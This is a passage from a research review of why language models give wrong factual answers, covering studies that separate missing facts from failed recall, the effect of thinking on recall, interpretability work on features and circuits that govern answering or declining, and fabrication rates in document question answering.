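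Real questions about one fact are not independent, so this exaggerates the effect. Calderon and colleagues also chose the two rules deliberately. They argue that one success is enough to show that a fact is encoded, but that someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is worded and in whichever direction it runs. That is a sensible definition of knowledge, but it makes the difference between the two percentages a poor measure of how often recall fails on a single question. A better measure is GPT-5's failure rate on direct questions, which was about 17% of the facts it had encoded when the question ran in the same direction as the text and only the passage was missing.

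The passage itself may also help the model produce the answer. Suppose that a band could have played its first gig at any of 1,000 venues, so that storing the right one takes about 10 bits, and that the weights hold only enough information to narrow these to 30. Other details in the passage, such as the city and the decade, might narrow the 30 to one. The model would then pass the encoding test and fail the bare question, and WikiProfile would record a lost key (a fact stored but not recalled), even though the weights held only part of the fact. One would expect such partial storage from the limits that Wang and colleagues describe. Calderon and colleagues tried to select answers that nobody could guess from the passage, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it for a partly stored fact. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would show how much the context alone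 helps.

Drawing the facts from Wikipedia makes them more likely to be encoded, because developers probably give it priority in training and many other sites repeat its contents. Calderon and colleagues also discarded a fact if any of its questions failed a check against web search, which probably removed some of the poorly documented ones. Such a collection must contain few facts that appear only once in the training data, which are the facts the singleton rate depends on. The finding that frontier models have encoded nearly everything in the collection is therefore little evidence that they have encoded a birthday mentioned in a single obituary.

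The prompts asked for a short answer and nothing else. Fewer than 5% of the responses were partial, unattempted or impossible to grade, and the scoring leaves these out. The models therefore almost always answered, even when they could not recall the fact. WikiProfile shows that recall failures turn into wrong answers when the prompt discourages declining. It was not designed to measure how often the models would instead say "I don't know" in these cases if the prompt allowed it.

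### One token of help

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a much smaller hint than a hundred words. They put the first token of the right answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The idea comes from research on people who cannot quite produce a word and often find it when given its first sound.

Sok and colleagues tested 16 open models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters on three sets of English general-knowledge questions. They gave the models the first token of the correct answer as a hint, and left out single-token answers because the hint would be the whole answer. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. For all but the three weakest models, the share was 40% to 50%, and it varied little with model size. A random first token lowered accuracy.

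A model given the first token of an answer might guess the rest without holding the fact, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P might say Paris without remembering anything about those games. The hint carries information, and it worked better when the first token was longer. In Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested.

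Sok and colleagues therefore added a control in which they gave the model the start of a wrong answer, such as L for London. The wrong answer was of the same type as the right one and about as probable under the model before the hint. If the hint works only by narrowing the options, the model should continue either start with equal confidence. Four models continued the right start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

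The effect is real but not large. A model would produce these figures if it always favored the right start on about 20% to 33% of questions and chose with even odds on the rest. But the control was a hard test, because it used only questions where the right start was not among the model's own likely candidates. For Llama-3.1 8B, this was the case for 57% of the errors. In the other 43%, the model had the right start among its candidates and chose a different one.

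Step-by-step reasoning and the hint correct many of the same errors. When Llama-3.1 8B reasoned through each question 16 times, it reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

This is not a remedy, because the researchers need the right answer to supply its first token. They also let Llama-3.1 8B try 36 first characters and pick the continuation it scored highest. For two-thirds of the questions, one of these continuations was correct, but the model usually gave a higher score to its own wrong start. It could prefer the right beginning to a comparable wrong one and still prefer the answer it was already inclined to give.

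### Answers that never come out

A more extreme case is a fact that the model seems to hold but never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question, they pair every right answer with every wrong one and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 means every right answer scores above every wrong one. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities, including the probability it gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. They can also come from a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity. If the classifier gives a clearly higher K than any score based on output probabilities, Gekhman and colleagues call the difference hidden knowledge.

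One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Gemma-2-9B gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76% and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Its output probabilities ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in only three of eight pairs, a K of 0.375. The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all the wrong answers, which raised K to 1.

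Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the internal K was on average 40% higher than the best external one. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the right answer never appeared in the samples, but the classifier ranked it first when the researchers added it to the list.

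The ratio of the two figures suggests that, for about a sixth of the questions the models always got wrong, the model had stored the answer but completely failed to produce it. The classifier found no such sign for the rest. Some of the answers in that sixth may be only partly stored, because the classifier can rank an answer first just by separating it from the wrong answers that the model happened to generate. That is easier than picking it out from everything the model could have written.

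Gekhman and colleagues also had the classifier choose among the 1,000 answers the model had written. Accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, but would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been on the list. The method missed most of the possible gain because it can only select answers that the model writes.

### Rewording the question

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give the model no hint and change only the wording of the question, the instructions and how the software samples tokens. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

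If the model never gets the answer right on any variant and never expresses doubt, Kim and colleagues call the error a confabulation. They chose this clinical term because they take it to mean errors that arise from missing or inaccessible knowledge. If the model never gets the answer right but expresses uncertainty at least once, they count the response as uncertain rather than a hallucination.

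Researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B short factual questions and labelled their errors. They first instructed the models only to answer, then added an instruction inviting them to reply "I don't know" if uncertain.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With an invitation to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

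The share of answerable questions hardly changed, which makes sense because the invitation adds no facts. But in at least some variants, the models expressed uncertainty in almost all the cases where they had previously confabulated. This is good evidence that a missing fact and an invented answer are separate problems, as the two hypothetical models with equal memories illustrated earlier.

The drop from 36% to 4% overstates the improvement. A question moves to the uncertain group if the model declines to answer just one of its variants, even if it invented answers to all the others.

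The criterion for semantic illusions is just as loose, because one right answer is enough to put a question in the group. When Kim and colleagues tried 30 rewordings of each question, Gemma typically answered 17% of them correctly for a question in this group, and Llama 13%. Some of these right answers could be lucky guesses. A model that guesses independently with a 10% chance of success each time will be right at least once in 30 attempts about 96% of the time. Most trivia answers are harder to guess than that, but some are not, such as a country or a year within a known decade.

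Kim and colleagues describe the rate of confabulation as an upper bound on inaccessible facts, because further rewordings can only turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion. This follows from their definition, but the rate is not an upper bound on missing facts, because a lucky guess also puts a missing fact in the answerable group.

Seven uncertainty-based repair methods, none of which had access to the rewordings, corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they had flagged and about 4% of the confabulations, which supports the distinction between the two. Few researchers seem to check which kind of error they have. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that about 15% concluded that models need external knowledge. Most of those papers had not tested whether a different wording, instruction or decoding setting would have been enough.

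### Facts held but misapplied

A model can hold every fact a question requires, recall each one when asked, and still answer wrongly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with pairs of similar scientists. The model reads a short biography that fits both scientists and a final detail that rules one out, then has to choose between them. In their example, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the final detail is that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because the theory is so closely tied to his name.

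For each of 2,925 questions, Hu and colleagues also asked two separate probe questions about the decisive detail, one for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking chose the wrong scientist on 23.9% of the questions. In 60.66% of these errors, it had answered both probes correctly. It had answered both wrong in 1.29% and just one wrong in about 38%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, errors fell from 699 to 5.

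The researchers tested eight combinations of model and thinking level. Depending on the combination, the model answered both probes correctly for 36% to 80% of its errors, and both incorrectly for at most 5.5%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest shares, 78% and 80%, but it erred on only about 3% of questions. It answered both probes correctly on more than 97% of all questions, so its mistakes would mostly fall on facts it could recall. A high share therefore doesn't mean that a model is especially bad at using its knowledge. Claude's error rates are more informative. It chose wrongly on 40% of the questions where it lacked at least one fact, and still on 19% of those where it had both. The test also undercounts missing facts, because a model that lacks both can guess the right scientist half the time.

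Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to how often associations occur in the training data. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one depend on these frequencies. But their proof assumes that the prompt does not change those odds. That comes close to assuming that the language model ignores the decisive detail, which is what the theory should explain.

In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so the simplest version of the explanation, that models just favor famous names, also fails. Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful associations are more specific, such as a link between a person and a particular prize or institution. This is plausible, but they could not measure how often such links occur in the training data.

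Hu and colleagues found similar errors on questions that did not depend on a stored biography. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions with traps of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The prompt already contained the relevant constraint, so better memory would not have helped. In both tests the model chooses between two given options, and Hu and colleagues exclude open-ended fabrication from their conclusions.

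### Why thinking brings facts back

More thinking cut Claude's errors on the scientist questions from 23.9% to 6.2%, which is not very surprising because the task involves a comparison. It is less obvious why thinking should help with a question that requires no working out, such as where Oasis first played.

In WikiProfile, models designed for thinking used it to recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Thinking improved Gemini-3-Pro's results by 20 points on obscure facts and 11 on popular ones, and it reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

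Calderon and colleagues found that, with thinking on, models that got a question right did so more consistently across the eight attempts. They concluded that thinking does not merely produce a wider variety of guesses, one of which is then right. The difference between encoded and unencoded facts also suggests that thinking retrieves something already in the weights, though this difference is not conclusive, because facts that a model cannot complete even with the passage are presumably harder in every respect.

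Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used Gemini-2.5-Flash to test two explanations of why thinking helps a model recall facts. One is that additional tokens give the network more computation before it answers, regardless of their content. The researchers replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on an easier set. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered. On the difficult set, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

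The other explanation for the benefit of thinking is that related facts lead the model to the one it needs. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model had first wrongly named Jitari Malla. It correctly named Birendra when the prompt listed the first nine kings. Meaningless text of similar length did not help in this case. Across all the questions, such lists recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured by how often the model gave the right answer at least once in repeated attempts.

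Thinking gives a model a way to recall facts, but also more opportunities to invent them. On the difficult set, the final answer was right in 41.4% of attempts when all the checked facts in the thinking were correct, and in 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions explain part of the difference, because they cause both false facts in the thinking and wrong final answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

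Models may not use the facts they hold as well as they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models did better on trivia questions when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they do not need for mathematics or coding. Further training with rewards for correct answers can also improve recall.

Step-by-step reasoning also helps a model check a statement. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write false sentences and later asked it to identify them. It caught 21.9% when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned first. The model is several generations old, and a falsehood written on request differs somewhat from one a model produces by mistake.

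### How many errors come from missing facts

The studies give very different answers to this question. The table shows how each one divides the errors it counted.

| Test | Errors counted | No sign of the fact | Evidence that the model held the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | facts not known even with thinking | under 30% | over 70% encoded but not recalled |
| Sok and colleagues, 13 of 16 models | wrong answers to questions whose right answer has several tokens | 50–60% | 40–50% corrected by the first token |
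| Gekhman and colleagues, *Inside-Out* | questions with no right answer in 1,000 attempts | about 84% | about 16% ranked first internally |
| Kim and colleagues, answer-only instructions | wrong first answers | 38%, including 2% uncertain | 62% right in some variant |
| Hu and colleagues, Claude with little thinking | wrong choice of scientist | 1% lacked both facts, 38% lacked one | 61% had both and misapplied them |

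Much of the variation in results comes from how strong a cue each test uses and how many successes it requires. A long passage prompts more recall than a single token, and succeeding on one of many variants is easier than ranking the right answer above every wrong one. Results also depend on which errors a test starts with. *Inside-Out* uses questions that a model has already missed 1,000 times, so few easy cases remain. WikiProfile counts an error whenever the model fails one of four questions, so its errors include many facts that the model can usually recall.

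The models differ in size too. Those in *Inside-Out* and in Kim and colleagues' study have 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the Gemma3 results suggest that models of this size lack many facts. GPT-5.2 is much larger and was tested on well-documented facts.

Only the scientist test can identify misapplied facts, because the researchers checked each fact separately in that test alone. In another study, the same mistake would look like a recall failure. If Claude chose Einstein under one wording and Fermi under another, Kim and colleagues would record a semantic illusion, even though Claude could recall both facts throughout.

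The middle column also includes facts that the weights hold but the cue did not bring out, so it doesn't measure missing facts. The column on the right includes some lucky guesses and facts that the weights hold only in part. Still, most errors that the strongest of these models make on facts covered by Wikipedia probably involve something they had at least partly stored. The results don't support the same conclusion about facts that appear rarely or never in the training data, where Kalai and colleagues expect most of the unavoidable errors. WikiProfile's ten questions could be written for facts that appear in only one known training document, and the share of facts missing from the weights would probably be much higher.

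## What the network's internals show about knowing and answering

Behavioural tests show only what a model answers. Researchers who have a model's weights can also trace the computation that leads to an answer and change parts of it, to test whether the parts of the network that recall a fact differ from those that control whether the model answers.

### Reading and altering activations

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayers process the information already at the current token. After the last layer, the network turns the list into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The numbers the network computes on a given prompt are called its activations.

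Researchers can read activations by training a classifier to predict something from them, as Gekhman and colleagues did to rank answers that the model never produced. Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns out of many thousands. These patterns are called features, and people can often tell what one represents. For example, one feature may be active whenever the text mentions Texas.

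A feature that is active on unfamiliar names and inactive on famous ones may cause a model to decline to answer, or it may be a by-product, like a speedometer needle, which tracks a car's speed without controlling it. Researchers can only tell which by intervening. They can mask a component by setting its output to zero, steer the model by adding extra amounts of a feature, or copy in a value from a run on a different prompt. If the answer changes, the part they altered can affect the answer.

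Even then, the model may not normally work that way. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, set out four claims of increasing strength:

- Association: the feature tracks a concept.
- Control: changing the feature changes the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: a value that the feature takes on ordinary prompts is enough to reproduce the behaviour.
- Use: the behaviour depends on the feature when the model runs normally.

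Steering often pushes a feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. It then demonstrates control, but neither sufficiency nor use.

### A default tendency to decline

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable copy of the model that replaced its MLP sublayers with 30 million features, then graphed how these features raised or lowered one another on a given prompt. Because the graph describes the copy, they tested the graph's predictions by altering features in the original model.

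One prompt was about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Haiku generated the answer that he plays pickleball when it continued the text outside a conversation format, but its reply as an assistant was an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him.

According to the graph, the conversation format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features, which push the model towards an apology. Names activate "unknown name" features by default, which strengthen this effect. When the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the features that promote the apology. Haiku then answers "Basketball". A separate path raises the probability of sports in general, whichever name the prompt contains.

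The researchers then activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt. Haiku stopped declining to answer and named seemingly random sports, including chess. The intervention changed whether Haiku answered without giving it any information about Batkin, which is good evidence that deciding to answer is at least partly separate from recall. When the researchers suppressed the same features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

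A model can recognise a name but be unable to produce the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, it declined. The "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough on the Karpathy prompt, Haiku declined that question too. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model recognised Karpathy's name and wrongly treated this as a sign that it could answer.

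This mechanism would also explain why Fan and colleagues' models declined questions about non-existent papers but invented details about obscure real ones. A made-up title activates nothing that would suppress the default of declining, but an obscure real title may be just familiar enough to suppress it.

In the Karpathy case, Haiku's weights may have contained a correct title that the model failed to recall. Karpathy has written widely cited papers, and the experiment included no hint or rewording that might have brought out a correct title. Suppressing the familiarity features replaces the false answer with a refusal whether or not the weights contain a correct title, so the refusal does not show whether they did.

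Some of the interventions also failed. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, though it should have if the graph were complete. Most interventions needed strengths well above the natural activations, and Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

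### Whether models use the familiarity signal

Che and Li tested a similar finding more strictly. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier identified two features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. One is more active when the model can answer at least two questions about an entity correctly, and the other, the unknown-entity feature, when it gets every question about the entity wrong. Che and Li confirmed that steering with the unknown-entity feature makes the model decline more often, from 33% to 79% of 400 questions about unknown entities.

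They then set the feature to a high but natural value at only the last token of the name. The share of declined questions rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Setting the feature to an extreme value at the same token raised the share by 12 points. Most of the 46-point effect of full steering therefore seems to depend on also altering the tokens after the name.

One test of recall asked Gemma about things with both a common name and a rare alias, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, or "BFP4F". Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying the whole residual stream at the name from the common-name question into the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. That feature tracks whether the model has facts about something, but increasing it does not help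 the model recall them.

Because a single feature may capture too little of the familiarity signal, Che and Li also altered activations along a direction, the average difference between activations on known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, giving known entities the value typical of unknown ones reproduced 89% of the natural gap in how often the model declined to answer. Giving unknown entities the value typical of known ones removed only 7% of that gap. For Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%.

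Llama thus declines when the signal marks an entity as unfamiliar, but it mostly keeps declining when that mark is removed. Other parts of the network may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the change. These results are evidence against a single switch that turns answering on and off. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that familiarity affects the decision, especially since Lindsey and colleagues altered groups of features in a different model.

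### The commit-abstain circuit

Familiarity with a subject is a poor guide when a question about it has no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied such questions in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), using ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of their test questions had answers. The rest were about things nobody knows, details missing from a supplied passage, or a chain of facts from which the researchers had removed one document.

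They measured each model's inclination to answer just before it wrote its first token:

margin = (highest logit of any token that starts an answer) − (highest logit of any token that starts a refusal)

The refusal group has 17 tokens, such as "Sorry", "Unclear" and "Unfortunately". A positive margin means that the model will probably answer, and the margin's sign matched the full response 97.6% of the time. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the answerable question had the higher margin in 81% of pairs on average. The networks therefore distinguished between the two kinds, but the margin was often positive for unanswerable questions too.

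Every component adds to the residual stream, so researchers can treat the margin as a sum of separate contributions. To find the important components, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of 72 to 87 candidates per model an adjustable setting, from off to fully on, and left the weights unchanged. They adjusted the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, once with added pressure to turn every component on and once with added pressure to turn every component off.

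They labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its dial stayed on despite the pressure to turn it off, and "abstention-promoting" if its dial stayed off despite the pressure to turn it on. The components with either label make up the circuit, which in the median model contains 5.2% of all attention heads and MLP sublayers. Contributions towards answering built up over the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the model went on to decline, and the push towards declining came after that. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate because this push comes late and is too weak.

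The labels are misleading, however. The dials respond to the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of whether the component pushes towards answering or abstaining. Suppose a component does nothing on answerable questions and lowers the margin by 1.5 on unanswerable ones. An abstention signal should do this, but the adjustment would keep the component on, and the method would label it commitment-promoting. The paper gives an example of the reverse case, in which a component pushes towards answering on every question, but more strongly on unanswerable ones, and the method labels it abstention-promoting.

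This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. Masking the "commitment-promoting" components made models answer more often, switching 31.7% of all test questions from declining to answering and 3.4% from answering to declining. The circuit clearly affects whether a model answers, but the account of early commitment and late correction relies partly on labels that do not identify whether a component promotes answering or declining.

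### How far steering the circuit helped

Nguyen and colleagues next amplified the abstention-promoting components. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model still answered.

| Model | Unaltered | Output × 3 | Output × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 19.5% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
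| Ministral 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 11.9% |

Tripling the output lowered the average from 29.6% to 19.7%. It removed 45% to 61% of the false answers in the Qwen and Phi models, 20% to 36% in the Llama and Ministral models, and less than 10% in Gemma. At a hundred times the normal output, nearly all the false answers returned except in Gemma, which improved. At that strength, the amplified output is so much larger than the rest of the residual stream that later layers receive little information about the question. Nguyen and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the abstention signals are inherently weak, but Che and Li's warning about unnatural values applies strongly here.

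The steering also made models decline more of the questions that had answers, 41.5% instead of 32.0%. Because the test contained equal numbers of questions with and without answers, the overall rate of wrong decisions barely changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%. The models declined more often but got no better at telling which questions they could answer. The loss in correct answers is at most 9.5 percentage points, since some of the answers the models no longer gave would have been wrong.

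Reading the circuit worked much better than amplifying it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components, and it made the right decision on 81.4% of test questions, compared with 69.2% for the margin. It wrongly declined only 12.7% of the answerable ones. A similar classifier that read components outside the circuit was right on only about 69% of questions. The circuit's components therefore carry information about whether a question has an answer, and much of it is lost when the network adds their contributions together.

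The study leaves out wrong answers to questions that have answers, so it does not cover a forgotten birthday or an invented title for a real paper. Some of its labels are also debatable. One "unanswerable" question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B said yes, which the study counted as an error, though few people would call it a fabrication.

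### Retrieval heads

When a fact is in the context window, the network has to carry it from there into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, traced this job to a small group of attention heads, which they named retrieval heads. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text, such as one recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco, and asked the model about it. For each token of the answer, they checked which earlier token each head attended to most. If that token lay in the hidden sentence and matched the one the model was writing, they counted it as copied by the head:

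retrieval score = (tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied) / (all tokens in the sentence)

In the tested models, which came from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50, roughly 5% of all heads, brought every model's performance on the test below 50%. Masking the same number of random heads reduced performance much less.

With only the strongest retrieval heads masked, a model might recall just part of the hidden sentence, mentioning the sandwich but leaving out the park. With more masked, it wrote fluent but invented answers, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. Models sometimes invented answers without any masking, and in those cases the retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the text instead of the hidden sentence.

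Masking hardly affected Mistral 7B when it answered benchmark questions directly, presumably from its weights. It hurt performance considerably when the model reasoned step by step, because the model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

Later work has kept the idea of specialized heads but changed how researchers identify them. *DeCoRe* (2024) also induced a hallucination in Llama 3 8B by masking ten retrieval heads, and used the contrast with the unmasked model to favor better-supported answers. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the original score counts only exact copying, so it may miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning. *DySCO* (2026), a method for generating answers from long texts, uses heads chosen by how strongly they attend from the question to the relevant text. *Head Dimension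 Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models of equal size and found that those with fewer, wider heads retrieved better from long texts.

The largest revision comes from *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026). Wu and colleagues had already noticed that weaker retrieval heads work only on certain words. Lin and colleagues tracked which heads were active at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 heads were copying at a typical step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Masking the heads active at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number from a fixed list of top-scoring heads.

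That comparison is somewhat biased against the fixed list, because the method first lets the model choose a token and then masks exactly the heads that pointed to it. Lin and colleagues claim that even a longer fixed list would miss most of the active heads, but their figures do not support this. They measure overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. With 13 active heads and a fixed list of 100, the maximum overlap is 0.13. They measured 0.124, which means that about 12 of the 13 active heads were on the list. The active heads change from word to word, but in this model they come mostly from the same tenth of the network's heads.

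### Misjudged familiarity and failed lookup

The Karpathy case involves parametric memory, while retrieval heads work on text in the context window, so the two findings explain different errors. They also concern different stages of an answer. Familiarity features affect whether the model answers, and retrieval heads affect whether it has the right words to answer with.

Failed lookup does not explain fabrication by itself, because a model with its retrieval heads masked could have replied that the text did not contain the answer. Wu and colleagues list three kinds of error: incomplete answers, inventions and passages copied from the wrong place. They do not list refusals, though this is only suggestive because their prompts may have encouraged an answer. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues could make Haiku answer by altering its "known answer" features, without giving it a fact. The decision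 to answer apparently does not depend on a reliable check that the lookup succeeded.

Both failures could occur in one conversation. If a user mentions her friend Anna's birthday, talks about Anna for another fifty pages and then asks for the date, the retrieval heads might fail to retrieve it, while the many mentions of Anna make her name familiar enough that the model answers anyway. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested whether names from the conversation activate the same familiarity features as famous names.

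Lindsey and colleagues' account, in which declining is the default, is in tension with Nguyen and colleagues' account, in which the inclination to answer builds up first. The different questions they used may explain the tension. Batkin's name is unfamiliar, whereas a question about multiple sclerosis is full of familiar terms that could suppress a default refusal early on. The models also had different training, and Haiku's developers may have taught it to decline more readily.

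### From small open models to frontier ones

Outside researchers can run these experiments only on models whose weights they can obtain, and most of the models here have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Nguyen and colleagues extended their classifier to two larger models, Gemma-3 27B and Qwen-3.5 35B, where it improved accuracy by about 6 points on new datasets, but they did not report steering results for either model. Haiku was a commercial product, but even in 2024 it was Anthropic's lightweight model.

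Retrieval heads probably exist in frontier models, since Wu and colleagues found them in every model they examined, including one with 34 billion parameters. However, which heads perform retrieval differs between model families. Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and versions derived from it, but below 0.1 between families.

Findings about the circuits for declining are harder to generalise. Gemma and Llama gave opposite results in Che and Li's test, and tripling the same kind of component had very different effects in Qwen and Gemma. If small models of similar size differ this much, a result from one is weak evidence about a frontier model with different training. Familiarity may also be less useful to a frontier model as a sign that it can answer, because Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that such a model may recognise a name but fail to recall the particular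 detail.

Thinking makes the comparison even harder. Nguyen and colleagues read the decision before the first token of the response, but a frontier model may write thousands of tokens of thinking before its final answer and change its decision in the process. It also has to retrieve information from that thinking, and failing to do so can cause an error even when the original question depended only on parametric memory.

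## Finding facts and inventing them in long documents

When a model answers questions about a document in its context window, researchers know exactly what text it can read. A wrong answer about something the document states means that the model failed to find or use it, and any specific answer about something the document never mentions is baseless. Researchers can therefore score failed lookup and invention separately, which is much harder for facts stored in the model's weights.

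### Documents written from a database

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran such a test on 35 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using about 172 billion tokens. Roig's program creates the answers before the documents, whereas in most tests of this kind people work out the answers from existing documents. The program fills a database with people, companies, properties and amounts, then uses templates, not a language model, to turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database serves as the answer key, so a program can score every reply.

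An earlier paper by the same author, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026), describes the method in more detail. The documents draw names from one shared set, so the agent who closed a lease may also appear in a sales report and a staff evaluation. In that study, the model read 110 documents at 32,000 tokens (32K) and 637 at 200K, so a longer input also contains many more similar names and leases.

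Some questions ask for a fact stated in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease. Roig calls the share of these that a model answers correctly its grounding score. Other questions are probes about something the documents don't contain, such as a company that none of them mentions or the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only right answer to a probe is "Unknown", "N/A" or an equivalent, and the fabrication rate is the share of probes that the model gets wrong. Roig also asks models to count or add up across documents, but leaves these questions out of both scores because a wrong total may just be bad arithmetic. Overall accuracy combines all the questions, so it cannot show whether finding facts and inventing them are related.

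The study tested all 35 models on the 32K text, but only 26 on the 128K text and 11 on the 200K text, mostly because the others did not support such lengths. It ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

### How often the models invented answers

The table gives the lowest fabrication rate each of nine models reached at any temperature. A dash means Roig did not test the model at that length.

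| Model | 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37% | 12.43% | – |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.06% | 9.72% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.20% | 16.88% | 27.52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

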